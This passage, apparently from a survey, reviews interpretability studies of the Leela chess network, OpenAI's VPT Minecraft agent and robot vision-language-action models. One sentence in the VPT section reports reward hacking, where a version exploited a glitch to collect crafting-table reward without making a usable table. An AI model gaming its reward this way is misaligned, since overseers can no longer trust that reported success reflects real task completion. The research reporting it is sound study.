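Cruz (2025) studied both questions in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz first sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In Cruz's notation, 112 means the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6.

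| Pattern | What happens | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player's follow-up lands where the opponent just moved | None stands out |
| 123 | Three different squares | None stands out |

The mechanism Jenner and colleagues found is therefore partly a mechanism for sacrifices. The 112 pattern dominates their data, since the first two moves share a landing square in 83% of the filtered puzzles and 47% of the original ones. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, plays a similar role in lines that don't.

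For longer lines, Cruz patched the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square often mattered, and its importance depended on the same kind of pattern as the third's. It mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, and hardly at all when the player was landing on the square the opponent had just reached. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths, although the pattern 12334 didn't fit. The seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and probes found it only slightly more often than in a network with random weights.

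To test whether the network considers several lines of play, Cruz needed positions where it had no clear preference between two first moves, with a clear continuation after each and four different landing squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network compares the two continuations. This result goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues had shown. But the effects were small, and some groups had as few as 36 puzzles. Cruz also says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

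Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated every MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does. They approximated the attention layers in a similar way, then traced the features that most affected each candidate move. For the network's top two moves, the two lists of 100 features shared only about 13, or 7% of the distinct features. The network thus seems to compute the candidates largely in parallel. Part of this separation follows from the network's design, since each move's logit depends on its own two squares.

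In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White can mate in one by taking on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. When they copied its activation onto h7, as if a rook defended that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. They also switched off the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, and the probability rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. A simpler possibility is that White's king is more exposed without that pawn, so the slower moves get worse and the mate becomes more probable by comparison.

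### A logit lens for Leela

The logit lens, which reads a choice of action from a middle layer, was not directly usable on this network, because Leela applies layer normalisation to the residual stream itself, after every attention block and every MLP:

new stream = LN( 2.34 · old stream + output of the block )

A block that outputs zero still changes the residual stream, because the normalisation rescales it. Normalising the stream only once at the end, as the usual logit lens does, would therefore give the policy head vectors unlike those it was trained on. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek instead set the output of every later block to zero but kept the later normalisations, without their constant shifts. They then passed all 64 squares to the unchanged policy head. They did not use the tuned lens, because it is trained to match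 the final layer and they wanted to find where earlier layers disagree with it.

They made a separate chess player from each layer and held a tournament. These are some of the ratings, on a scale where the full network has 2,268:

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input embedding | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

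The playing strength of the intermediate policies rises quickly at first, barely changes from layer 5 to layer 10, and then climbs steeply. In one puzzle, the preferred move was a queen move at the input and then a greedy capture in the early layers. The correct knight sacrifice first became the preferred move at layer 6, lost its place to a queen check at layers 9 and 10 and to a rook move at layer 12, and was clearly preferred at the end. Because the intermediate policies make sense as chess, the lens probably shows something real about the network.

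### Puzzles solved midway and lost

In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues and also required the full network to find the rest of the line once given the first move. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and almost half of the lines end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead of the winning one.

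A middle layer may pick the right move by chance, because its weaker policy tends to choose captures and checks. More than three-quarters of the forgotten solutions are captures, and a similar share are checks, so some of them may have been found this way. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the puzzles with forgotten solutions. The third move's square again had an outsized effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

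Another experiment tested whether the middle layers needed the look-ahead. It used 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13, one layer before the end. Cutting a single attention weight in head L12H12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for cutting the head's largest other weight. Cutting the first weight together with the matching weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4%. The network evidently calculated the answer in a good part of these puzzles. The evidence is weaker for the rest, although information could also have travelled by routes that were not cut.

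In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention block and was lost only in the last MLP.

### Steering against a preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, they borrowed hand-written scoring terms from an old version of the engine Stockfish, which the AlphaZero probing study had also used as concepts. Each term gives a position a number for something like king safety. A layer's preference for a concept is the average change that its moves would bring about:

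preference = Σ over moves m of (probability of m) × (value after m − value before m)

A layer's preference for king safety is the average change in king safety across the possible moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. If a quiet move improves king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 40, a layer that gives them 60% and 40% has a preference of 6 − 16 = −10, and a layer that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of 9 − 4 = 5. Over 10,000 positions from games between computers, preferences in the late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from moves that make threats.

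To test whether this shift harms play, Sandmann and colleagues intervened on it. They calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases the full network's preference for a concept, averaged it over many ordinary positions, and added a multiple of it at every square. The best setting, at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it. Random directions did far worse.

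This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't prove that steering only uncovers answers the network already had. With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Weakening a network's preference for safety will help with puzzles anyway, since their solutions are often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether steering just promotes captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explains only part of the effect. In the forgotten puzzles that steering at layer 2 recovered, about three-quarters of the gain for the right move appeared only in the last layer, which fits the idea that steering weakens a late override. They measured the steered network on puzzles, so it could still play worse over whole games.

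### From a mechanism to a prediction

In the forgotten puzzles, L12H12 copies the right follow-up to the right square, but the network doesn't play the winning move. The copying therefore doesn't reliably predict the network's move, and a wrong move doesn't show that the network lacked the answer. Most studies of learned algorithms, including work on planning in recurrent networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban, look at cases where the algorithm succeeds, so they provide little evidence about how often something else determines the output.

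For Leela, the prediction would usually hold. The percentages Sandmann and colleagues report imply that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten. The override is also useful on the whole. A policy read from layer 13 finds the right move on only 76.7% of the solved puzzles, so removing the last layer to recover the forgotten puzzles would lose many more.

The fault probably arises because the network learned that caution works in ordinary games and applied this to positions where it doesn't. The training target isn't the cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the targets on each forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

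The agent's behavior also depends on the system around the network. With its normal search limited to 8 positions, Leela solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 92.0% at 128 positions and 99.1% at 2,048. Search helps because the value head's average estimate of the player's chance of winning rises from 21.6% before the winning move to 75.6% after it, so trying the move is enough for the search to identify it as good. Auditing the policy network alone would therefore suggest a more cautious player than the engine people play against.

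### Positions outside the puzzle set

Filtering the puzzles made the look-ahead visible but also limits what the results cover. Every puzzle has one winning move and a nearly forced reply from the opponent, whereas most positions in real games allow several reasonable moves and give the opponent a real choice. Tests on these puzzles therefore can't show whether the network weighs different replies, which is a large part of what chess players mean by calculation.

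Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles that the network solved, because they needed to know which line to look for. If the network often looks ahead along a wrong line, their method would miss it. The forgotten puzzles fill part of this gap, but they too have a known solution that some layer had found.

The effects are generally weaker in the 17% of the set's puzzles where the opponent doesn't move to the first move's target square. In these puzzles, zeroing the one weight of L12H12 that carries the third move does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095, which is the reverse of the main result for this head.

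The causal experiments also cover only one trained network. Jenner et al. and Cruz used a copy adjusted to ignore the game's previous moves, which makes altered boards easier to construct. Sandmann et al. mostly used the original. They also saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they steered only the original.

Nobody has yet measured how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. A researcher could sample positions from normal games, find the best line in each with a long search by the full engine, and repeat the patching on the squares of that line. Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in training, or on chess with slightly different rules. Unfamiliar positions would be the clearer test, because even a network that calculates correctly under the old rules would fail under new ones.

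## VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft from video

Unlike Leela's network, which receives the whole board and runs once per position, VPT receives only the picture on a Minecraft player's screen and must choose key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second for minutes at a time. OpenAI released it in 2022, and with about 250 million parameters it was one of the largest agents of its kind with public weights. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied many of the standard interpretability tools to VPT. The paper reports findings about the agent's memory and one alarming mistake it makes, along with practical problems that rarely arise in a grid world.

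### From unlabelled video to a diamond pickaxe

People post huge amounts of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. OpenAI's researchers paid contractors to play while software logged their actions. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play to infer the action at each frame from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. According to *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings held out from training. The researchers then used it to label 70,000 hours of web video and trained the policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

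The cloned policy could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table. The researchers trained it further by behavioral cloning on videos of the first minutes of new games, then with a method related to PPO for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. The agent earned rewards for 15 kinds of item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, from 1/20 for a plank to 8 for the pickaxe.

An extra term in the loss penalised the policy for drifting from its cloned version. This protected skills such as smelting iron, which bring no reward until the agent has gathered the ingredients. Without the term, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The penalty's weight shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 14% of its initial value.

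The finished agent gets an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal got them in 57%, 15% and 12%.

VPT shrinks each frame to 128 × 128 pixels, and a stack of convolutional layers turns it into a single vector. A transformer with four layers and 16 heads per layer processes these vectors, one token per frame. Unlike a decision transformer, it doesn't receive a target return or its past actions as input, so the frames are its only source of information about them. Its context holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

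### How six seconds of memory might be enough

When VPT succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes 3 to 10 minutes, or at least 3,600 frames, but it can look back at only 128 of them. The current frame may often be enough for it to choose what to do next. If the screen shows a stone pickaxe and no iron one, it needs to find iron ore. But the agent can still manage when its items are in unusual slots, or in parts of the inventory that are visible only with the menu open, so Jucys and colleagues suspected that it also relies on earlier frames.

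Jucys and colleagues plotted how much each head attended to each of the past 128 frames over the first 1,000 frames of an episode. At least one head always attended to the last three or four frames. Some heads also kept attending to particular older frames until these dropped out of the context. These key frames included the moments just after a block of dirt or cobblestone broke, and a pop-up message that appears when the player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues speculate that the recent frames show what is happening now and the key frames show which stage of the task the agent has reached.

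Several individual heads have regular habits. In this table the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.

| Head | What it attends to |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | The previous frame whenever the inventory is open |
| 0.9 | The previous frame, but the current one when the inventory opens or closes |
| 1.2 | Mostly every fourth frame |
| 2.2 | The current frame when the agent looks up, and often key frames otherwise |

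Head 1.2 kept its pattern even when the researchers showed the network the first frame of an episode 1,000 times in a row, so the pattern doesn't depend on changes in the picture. Frame skipping can't explain it either, because training never skipped frames. The head may have adapted to the attack animation, in which the arm on the screen repeats its swing every four frames.

To see whether VPT needs its memory, Jucys and colleagues reset the memory at every frame. The agent barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. This doesn't test the key-frame idea because the reset also removes the recent frames. A better test would hide only the key frames and let the agent keep playing.

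The six-second limit isn't strict. When the researchers replaced a single frame with a picture of the open inventory, head 0.1 attended mainly to that frame for most of the time it stayed in the context. After the frame had left the context, the agent's action probabilities still differed by around 0.1% from those in the unaltered run. Each layer reads vectors that the layer below computed from its own past 128 frames, so information from about 26 seconds earlier could in principle pass through the four layers and affect the agent's actions.

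### The villager under the leaves

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Unlike reward hacking, it can occur even when the training reward is correct. VPT's training also produced reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how one version exploited a glitch to get the reward for a crafting table without making a usable one. A version first trained to imitate early-game videos did not do this.

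Villagers are computer-controlled characters, and some wear brown. Vision networks often recognise objects by incidental cues, so Jucys and colleagues guessed that VPT might mistake a brown villager under green leaves for a tree. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran away and it gave up. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, kept the leaves and logs above, and held the villager still with four invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

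The agent's behaviour fits the guess that it is following its tree-chopping routine. In one recorded episode, it hits the villager for a few seconds, about as long as a log takes to chop, then looks up and starts on the logs above. In another, it opens its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping a tree, and finds nothing there. A coloured map of the main patterns in the fifth convolutional layer offers some support, since it showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. However, the map compresses many channels into three colours, so it could easily have lost such a boundary.

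It is debatable whether this counts as a wrong goal. An agent that seeks wood and misidentifies a villager has the goal its designers intended but misperceives the world, whereas the CoinRun agent ignored a coin it could see. The distinction matters for interpretability because a mistake in recognising objects may arise in the image layers, before the attention heads. Jucys and colleagues didn't find where the mistake arose. They also tested only the finished agent, so it is unclear whether the mistake came from copying people or from the later reward training. OpenAI published its trained weights, and running the same test on the earlier versions would help to answer this.

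The discovery itself came from a hunch about vision networks and from watching the agent play, rather than from its activations.

### Why the agent is hard to experiment on

Experiments are harder to repeat with VPT than with GPT-2, where a researcher can change one word of a prompt and run the model again. Recreating a situation for VPT means recreating the game world and the actions that led up to it. Even identical starts give different results, because the program picks each action at random according to the network's probabilities. In about 100 runs with one villager under leaves on the left and another on the right, VPT went to each about half the time. In several runs it passed both and headed for trees further off, and once it turned round and went the other way.

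A few runs can therefore mislead. Jucys and colleagues gave the agent an iron pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which earns about 20 times as much reward as a log. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. In another test, it started with enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, before they had begun recording, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to find trees. This didn't happen again for over 500 episodes. In most of the others, it used the logs and carried on with the task.

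Each episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time. If an ablation lowers the rate of villager killing from 30% to 25%, a researcher needs about 1,250 episodes with the ablation and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. That takes about 625 hours of processor time, so testing thousands of components this way isn't feasible.

The total reward doesn't help much, because it mostly shows whether the agent still works, and an agent can behave quite differently for the same score. Killing a villager is an extreme case. None of the 15 rewarded items involves villagers, so the agent loses only time by doing it.

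### Removing one output value at a time

In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Sonia Joseph and colleagues had already looked for important heads by mean-ablating one head at a time. They found that head 0.9 had a large effect on the attack logits, but removing it barely changed how well the agent played.

Jucys and colleagues made finer ablations and replayed a recording to avoid the randomness. They saved 300 frames, or 15 seconds, in which VPT runs to the villager, punches it and then looks up at the logs. The network always produces the same probabilities for the same frames, so any change must come from the ablation. At each frame, they set one of the 128 numbers that a head outputs to zero, recorded the new action probabilities and restored the number before ablating the next. With 16 heads in each of four layers, this took 128 × 16 × 4 = 8,192 ablations per frame, or about 2.5 million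 for the recording. Mean ablation gave similar results.

In the one frame they show in detail, the most influential numbers in the first layer belonged to head 0.9, in agreement with the earlier study. They then compared the largest effect at each frame with the agent's original probability of attacking. Ablating a single number had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain, not when this probability was near 0% or 100%. In front of a tree, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%.

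Part of this result may come from the measure. Suppose an ablation lowers the log odds of attacking by 1. A probability of 50% then falls to 27%, while a probability of 99.99% falls only to 99.97%. Jucys and colleagues saw almost the same pattern with log probabilities and concluded that scaling was not the explanation. But log probabilities also flatten near 100%, falling in this example by 0.62 in the first case and by less than 0.0002 in the second. They don't flatten near 0%, and the log plot did show some effect at the start of the episode, when the probability was near 0%. Plotting log odds, the measure that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela, would show whether the ablations have less effect inside the network when the agent is certain.

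In practice, removing one number rarely changes what a confident agent does, perhaps because other heads carry the same information. Jucys and colleagues suggest cutting the connections between heads instead, as in circuit studies of language models.

A cruder test also suggested that uncertain actions are easier to disturb. The researchers replaced 128 frames with solid red, which in effect wiped the agent's memory. The probability of attacking the tree returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, while the less certain camera movements took much longer to recover. The agent was facing the tree then, so it may not have needed its memory to attack.

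### Two attempts to change the behaviour

The agent's certainty about real trees suggested a simple safeguard of blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. In a preliminary trial, VPT stopped punching the air as it ran and left the villager alone. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass and could no longer complete its task.

Jucys and colleagues also tried steering the agent. They recorded the output of the first transformer layer's MLP with a tree in view and again in an empty field, then added three times the difference while the agent played. VPT kept punching even with no tree nearby. When they subtracted the same vector, it failed to punch a tree directly in front of it. Unlike the replayed ablations, these were closed-loop tests, and they show that the vector affects the decision to attack. But the edit also destroyed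 skills the agent had before, and the vector captures other differences between the two scenes besides the tree.

### 140 versions of the agent

Jucys and colleagues compared their position to that of a biology lab with a single rat. They briefly tried the agent from *STEVE-1* (2023), for which Shalev Lifshitz and colleagues had spent about $60 on computing to tune VPT to follow written instructions. When told to chop trees near a village, the agent ran to a house and spent several minutes taking it apart. Village houses contain real logs, so this is weaker evidence of a mistake than the villager case.

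*MultiSTEVE-1s*, from 2026, provides 140 versions of VPT to study, all tuned with the STEVE-1 procedure and the same settings, with over 1,000 checkpoints saved during training. The versions differ only in the randomness of their training. Some differ only by the smallest possible change to a single starting weight, yet they behaved almost as differently from each other as versions whose starting weights and data order both varied.

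Several of the known attention heads kept their roles in the new versions, so the descriptions of VPT's heads apply to more than one network. But how strongly the heads attended to the same meaningful frame varied a good deal between versions. The agents were about equally capable at familiar tasks, but in one villager test, one agent killed the villager less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. The earlier figure of 30% therefore describes a single network, and a researcher could not tell which agent is dangerous to villagers from its normal performance or from a list of what its heads do.

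Interpretability work on transformer agents in 3D games still seems to centre on VPT and its relatives. SIMA, a more advanced agent from Google DeepMind, was not available to outside researchers when Jucys and colleagues chose VPT. Newer work often starts from vision-language models, which process both text and images. *GROW* (2026) adapts a reinforcement learning method for language models to vision-language agents in open-world games, and *EviCraft* (2026) tests whether Minecraft agents can find things they can't see. Comparing 140 versions of a vision-language agent would probably take far more computation than it did with STEVE-1.

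## Vision-language-action models that control robots

Models that control robots, like many newer game agents, are usually built from vision-language models. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs commands for a robot arm. Several groups have examined the activations of these models since 2025, but they disagree about whether the features they find represent general skills or memories of particular demonstrations.

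### From a picture to a movement

OpenVLA is a single transformer with seven billion parameters, built from the language model Llama 2. It takes an image as a sequence of patch tokens, followed by the instruction, and generates seven action tokens one at a time. Six of them set the change in the hand's position and orientation, and the seventh sets the gripper. Each action token selects one of 256 bins (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*). If an axis ran from −1 to 1, each bin would be about 0.008 wide.

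π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, divides the work between two networks. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, describe its design. A backbone of 18 layers, taken from the vision-language model PaliGemma, turns each camera picture into 256 tokens and reads them with the instruction. A smaller network of 18 layers, the action expert, attends to the backbone's keys and values and produces a chunk of future actions as continuous numbers. It does this by flow matching. The chunk starts as random noise, and at each of ten steps the expert predicts the direction in which to move it:

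new chunk = old chunk + (1/10) · predicted direction

After the last step, the noise has become a short sequence of arm commands. The robot carries out the first few, and the network then runs again on new pictures.

OpenVLA has a logit for each action bin, but π0.5 has no action logits, so logit attribution and the logit lens can't be applied to its actions. Researchers therefore mostly judge an intervention by how the robot arm moves.

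Most VLAs learn entirely by behavioural cloning. They copy a large, mixed collection of demonstrations from many robots, then a smaller set for one robot or task. A few are also trained with reinforcement learning. π*0.6, which Amin and colleagues improved with RECAP, learned from its own attempts after cloning, and the work that pooled the experience of 96 robots used a similar approach. The studies below examine only cloned policies, so they don't test how reinforcement learning changes a robot policy.

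Two collections of demonstrations, LIBERO and DROID, come up repeatedly. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each, and DROID contains recordings of real robot arms in many different places. Swann and colleagues point out that VLAs can have success rates above 90% on LIBERO but nearly zero when testers systematically alter the scenes. This is the main reason for suspecting memorisation.

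### Looking for words in the MLPs

An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, with weights that depend on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the network's last matrix shows which tokens it most favours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens. A vector counted as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. For example, one vector in PaliGemma favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". Meaningful vectors were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained models output only actions. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons switched to favouring action tokens.

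Häon and colleagues tested whether these words affect movement by fixing the activations of 10 or 20 neurons related to "fast" or "slow" while OpenVLA performed ten long LIBERO tasks. On average, the arm moved 27.7% farther with the "fast" neurons fixed than with the "slow" ones. Steering neurons related to "up" had an effect of 0.098 when applied to all layers, 0.086 to the late layers alone and only 0.007 to the early ones.

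Häon and colleagues tested steering on a physical robot, with mixed results. They tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin and 120 of carrying a toy seal, with varied heights and speeds. Over ten runs each, steering towards "low" lowered the arm's path and steering towards "slow" reduced its speed, but steering towards "high" or "fast" looked the same as not steering. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions while the computer recorded what each steered version would have done, so the test wasn't closed-loop and errors from steering couldn't build up. The main measurements were of distance, height and speed, so it is unclear how well the robot did its task while steered.

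Probes allow more precise control when the researcher already knows which property to change. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues steered the robot in closed loop by combining linear probes with the smallest edit needed to change the probe's output.

### Sparse autoencoders and the memorised features

Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two versions of π0.5 and on OpenVLA. In π0.5, they took activations from layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both the backbone and the action expert. Before training, they averaged the activations of all tokens in a time step into one vector. Each autoencoder for π0.5 had as many features as its input had dimensions, because larger ones left many features unused.

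Most features made sense to a person. Out of 120 that Swann and colleagues sampled and inspected, they could interpret 95. Many of these, however, responded to one particular scene or episode. To separate such memorised features from general ones, they measured four things about each feature:

- onsets: how many times it switches on, on average, in an episode where it is active
- coverage: the share of all episodes in which it is active
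- strength: its average peak in those episodes
- run length: how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode

They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO it was

score = −4.20 + 1.89 · onsets + 1.80 · coverage + 0.52 · strength − 0.36 · run length

with the probability that the feature is general equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Applied to every feature in all the layers they read in the backbone of π0.5 and in OpenVLA, the classifiers gave these totals:

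| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 on DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The OpenVLA row is the least certain because Swann and colleagues name a version of the model tuned on the Spatial suite, but they collected its activations on the Goal suite, which they describe as its training data.

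Some general features can be used to steer the robot. Feature 128 of backbone layer 5 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Swann and colleagues added a multiple of its direction to every token from the tenth time step onwards, and in three LIBERO tasks the arm went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Raising this feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the arm pushed the basket out of the way. Both results match the features' interpretations, but Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects when steered.

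The comparison of training methods is only suggestive. With ordinary tuning on DROID, the median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and later fell to about 0.18. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a method that stops the action expert's training from degrading the backbone.

### Injecting one task into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether a policy follows the instruction or replays a movement tied to a place. They applied activation patching over whole episodes in five VLAs, recording activations while a policy did task A and inserting them while it was looking at the scene for task B. The patch overwrote the residual stream at every action token and time step. They then counted how often the resulting actions were closer to those recorded for task A than to those for task B, excluding near-ties. π0.5's actions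 were closer to task A's 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean that the actions resembled A and B equally often.

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 stores movements bound to fixed coordinates, but their 99.6% result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18, with values from task A. That leaves almost no computation to respond to scene B, so the arm would probably follow task A even if the policy understood tasks in a general way.

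Grant and colleagues removed the instruction from OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. On the Object suite, its success rate fell only from 99.2% to 96.0%, because the scene alone shows which task to do. On the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't show this, success fell from 98.8% to 12.0%. On a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been when the activations were recorded. In all 50 runs with injected activations, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing.

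They also tested autoencoders by writing the reconstructed activations back into the running network. When they averaged the 50 action tokens of π0.5 before reconstruction, its success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction error was at most 5%. Averaging did not affect SmolVLA's success. The differences between π0.5's action tokens therefore carry information that the policy needs to work.

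### Features tied to events

Swann and colleagues named features by watching videos, so a person had to review each feature. Jin and colleagues instead used a program that finds key moments from the arm's path. It selects the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path, which gives roughly four to seven moments per episode. The program groups similar moments across episodes of the same task, such as all the grasps, and scores each feature by whether its activation spikes, rises or drops at those moments. The autoencoders worked on individual tokens.

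Before testing any feature, Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% in every layer they tried. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero at layers 0 and 16 and to 34.8% at layer 31, the last one, even though the reconstructions captured over 90% of the variance. They attribute this to the action tokens, because a small error can push the network into the wrong bin, which puts the arm in the wrong place, and the errors build up. In typical failures, the arm almost stopped moving and never recovered.

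They then switched off one feature at a time and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. The table gives average success rates after switching off a top-ranked or a random feature.

| Location | Untouched | Event-linked feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
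| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Only OpenVLA shows a clear benefit from selecting features by events. In the same test, removing its most active features overall cut success only to 63.5%. In the action expert of π0.5, removing the most active features did as much damage as removing the event-linked ones, probably because either removal takes away a large part of the vector. Removing one feature from the backbone of π0.5 has little effect, but Swann and colleagues did see an effect when they added a large amount of one. Amplifying a feature can therefore change behaviour that doesn't depend on that feature.

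Changing a model's internal features can alter how a robot moves without changing its success rate. Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in layer 5 of the action expert by half, and the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average in one task. A different feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in another task. All 50 of these runs succeeded. They had picked the first feature at random. When a physical robot was told to approach red or yellow chips, weakening selected features in the last layer of the action expert left its arm farther from the correct chips.

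These studies all give each feature a single direction, so it can only be stronger or weaker. Describing a movement across a table takes two numbers. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) uses features with several dimensions, which should better suit positions and directions of movement.

### Named features in MIND

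The most thorough test of feature names so far comes from MIND, a method for detecting and explaining robot failures (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*). They trained autoencoders on the activations of individual tokens, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For OpenVLA, they used activations from layer 20, which gave 16,384 features, about 50 of them active at each token. They also studied layers 7, 11 and 15 of both networks in π0.5, and the action expert of LingBot-VLA.

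They fixed a list of concepts before looking at any feature. State concepts describe the present, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true. A feature can take a concept as its name if it passes three tests:

1. The concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires (precision).
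2. The feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true (recall).
3. The feature fires at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the rule names the feature after the one with the highest recall. The rule also tries several thresholds for what counts as firing. For example, if the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames, and a feature fires in 57 of those frames and 3 others, its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.057. The rule therefore names it "gripper closing next".

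The name must then pass again on episodes that were not used to choose it. The feature must fire in at least five of these episodes, with no single episode supplying more than half of the firings. For OpenVLA, these episodes included eight new starting positions for familiar tasks and a tenth task not used in any part of MIND. Depending on the suite, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names at new starting positions. Single neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA produced no valid names. A second autoencoder with a different random start found 81–83% of the named features again.

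This is a much better check than asking someone to describe a feature's strongest examples, but the recall threshold is low, so a feature may not activate in 95% of the cases its name describes.

### Holding a feature on

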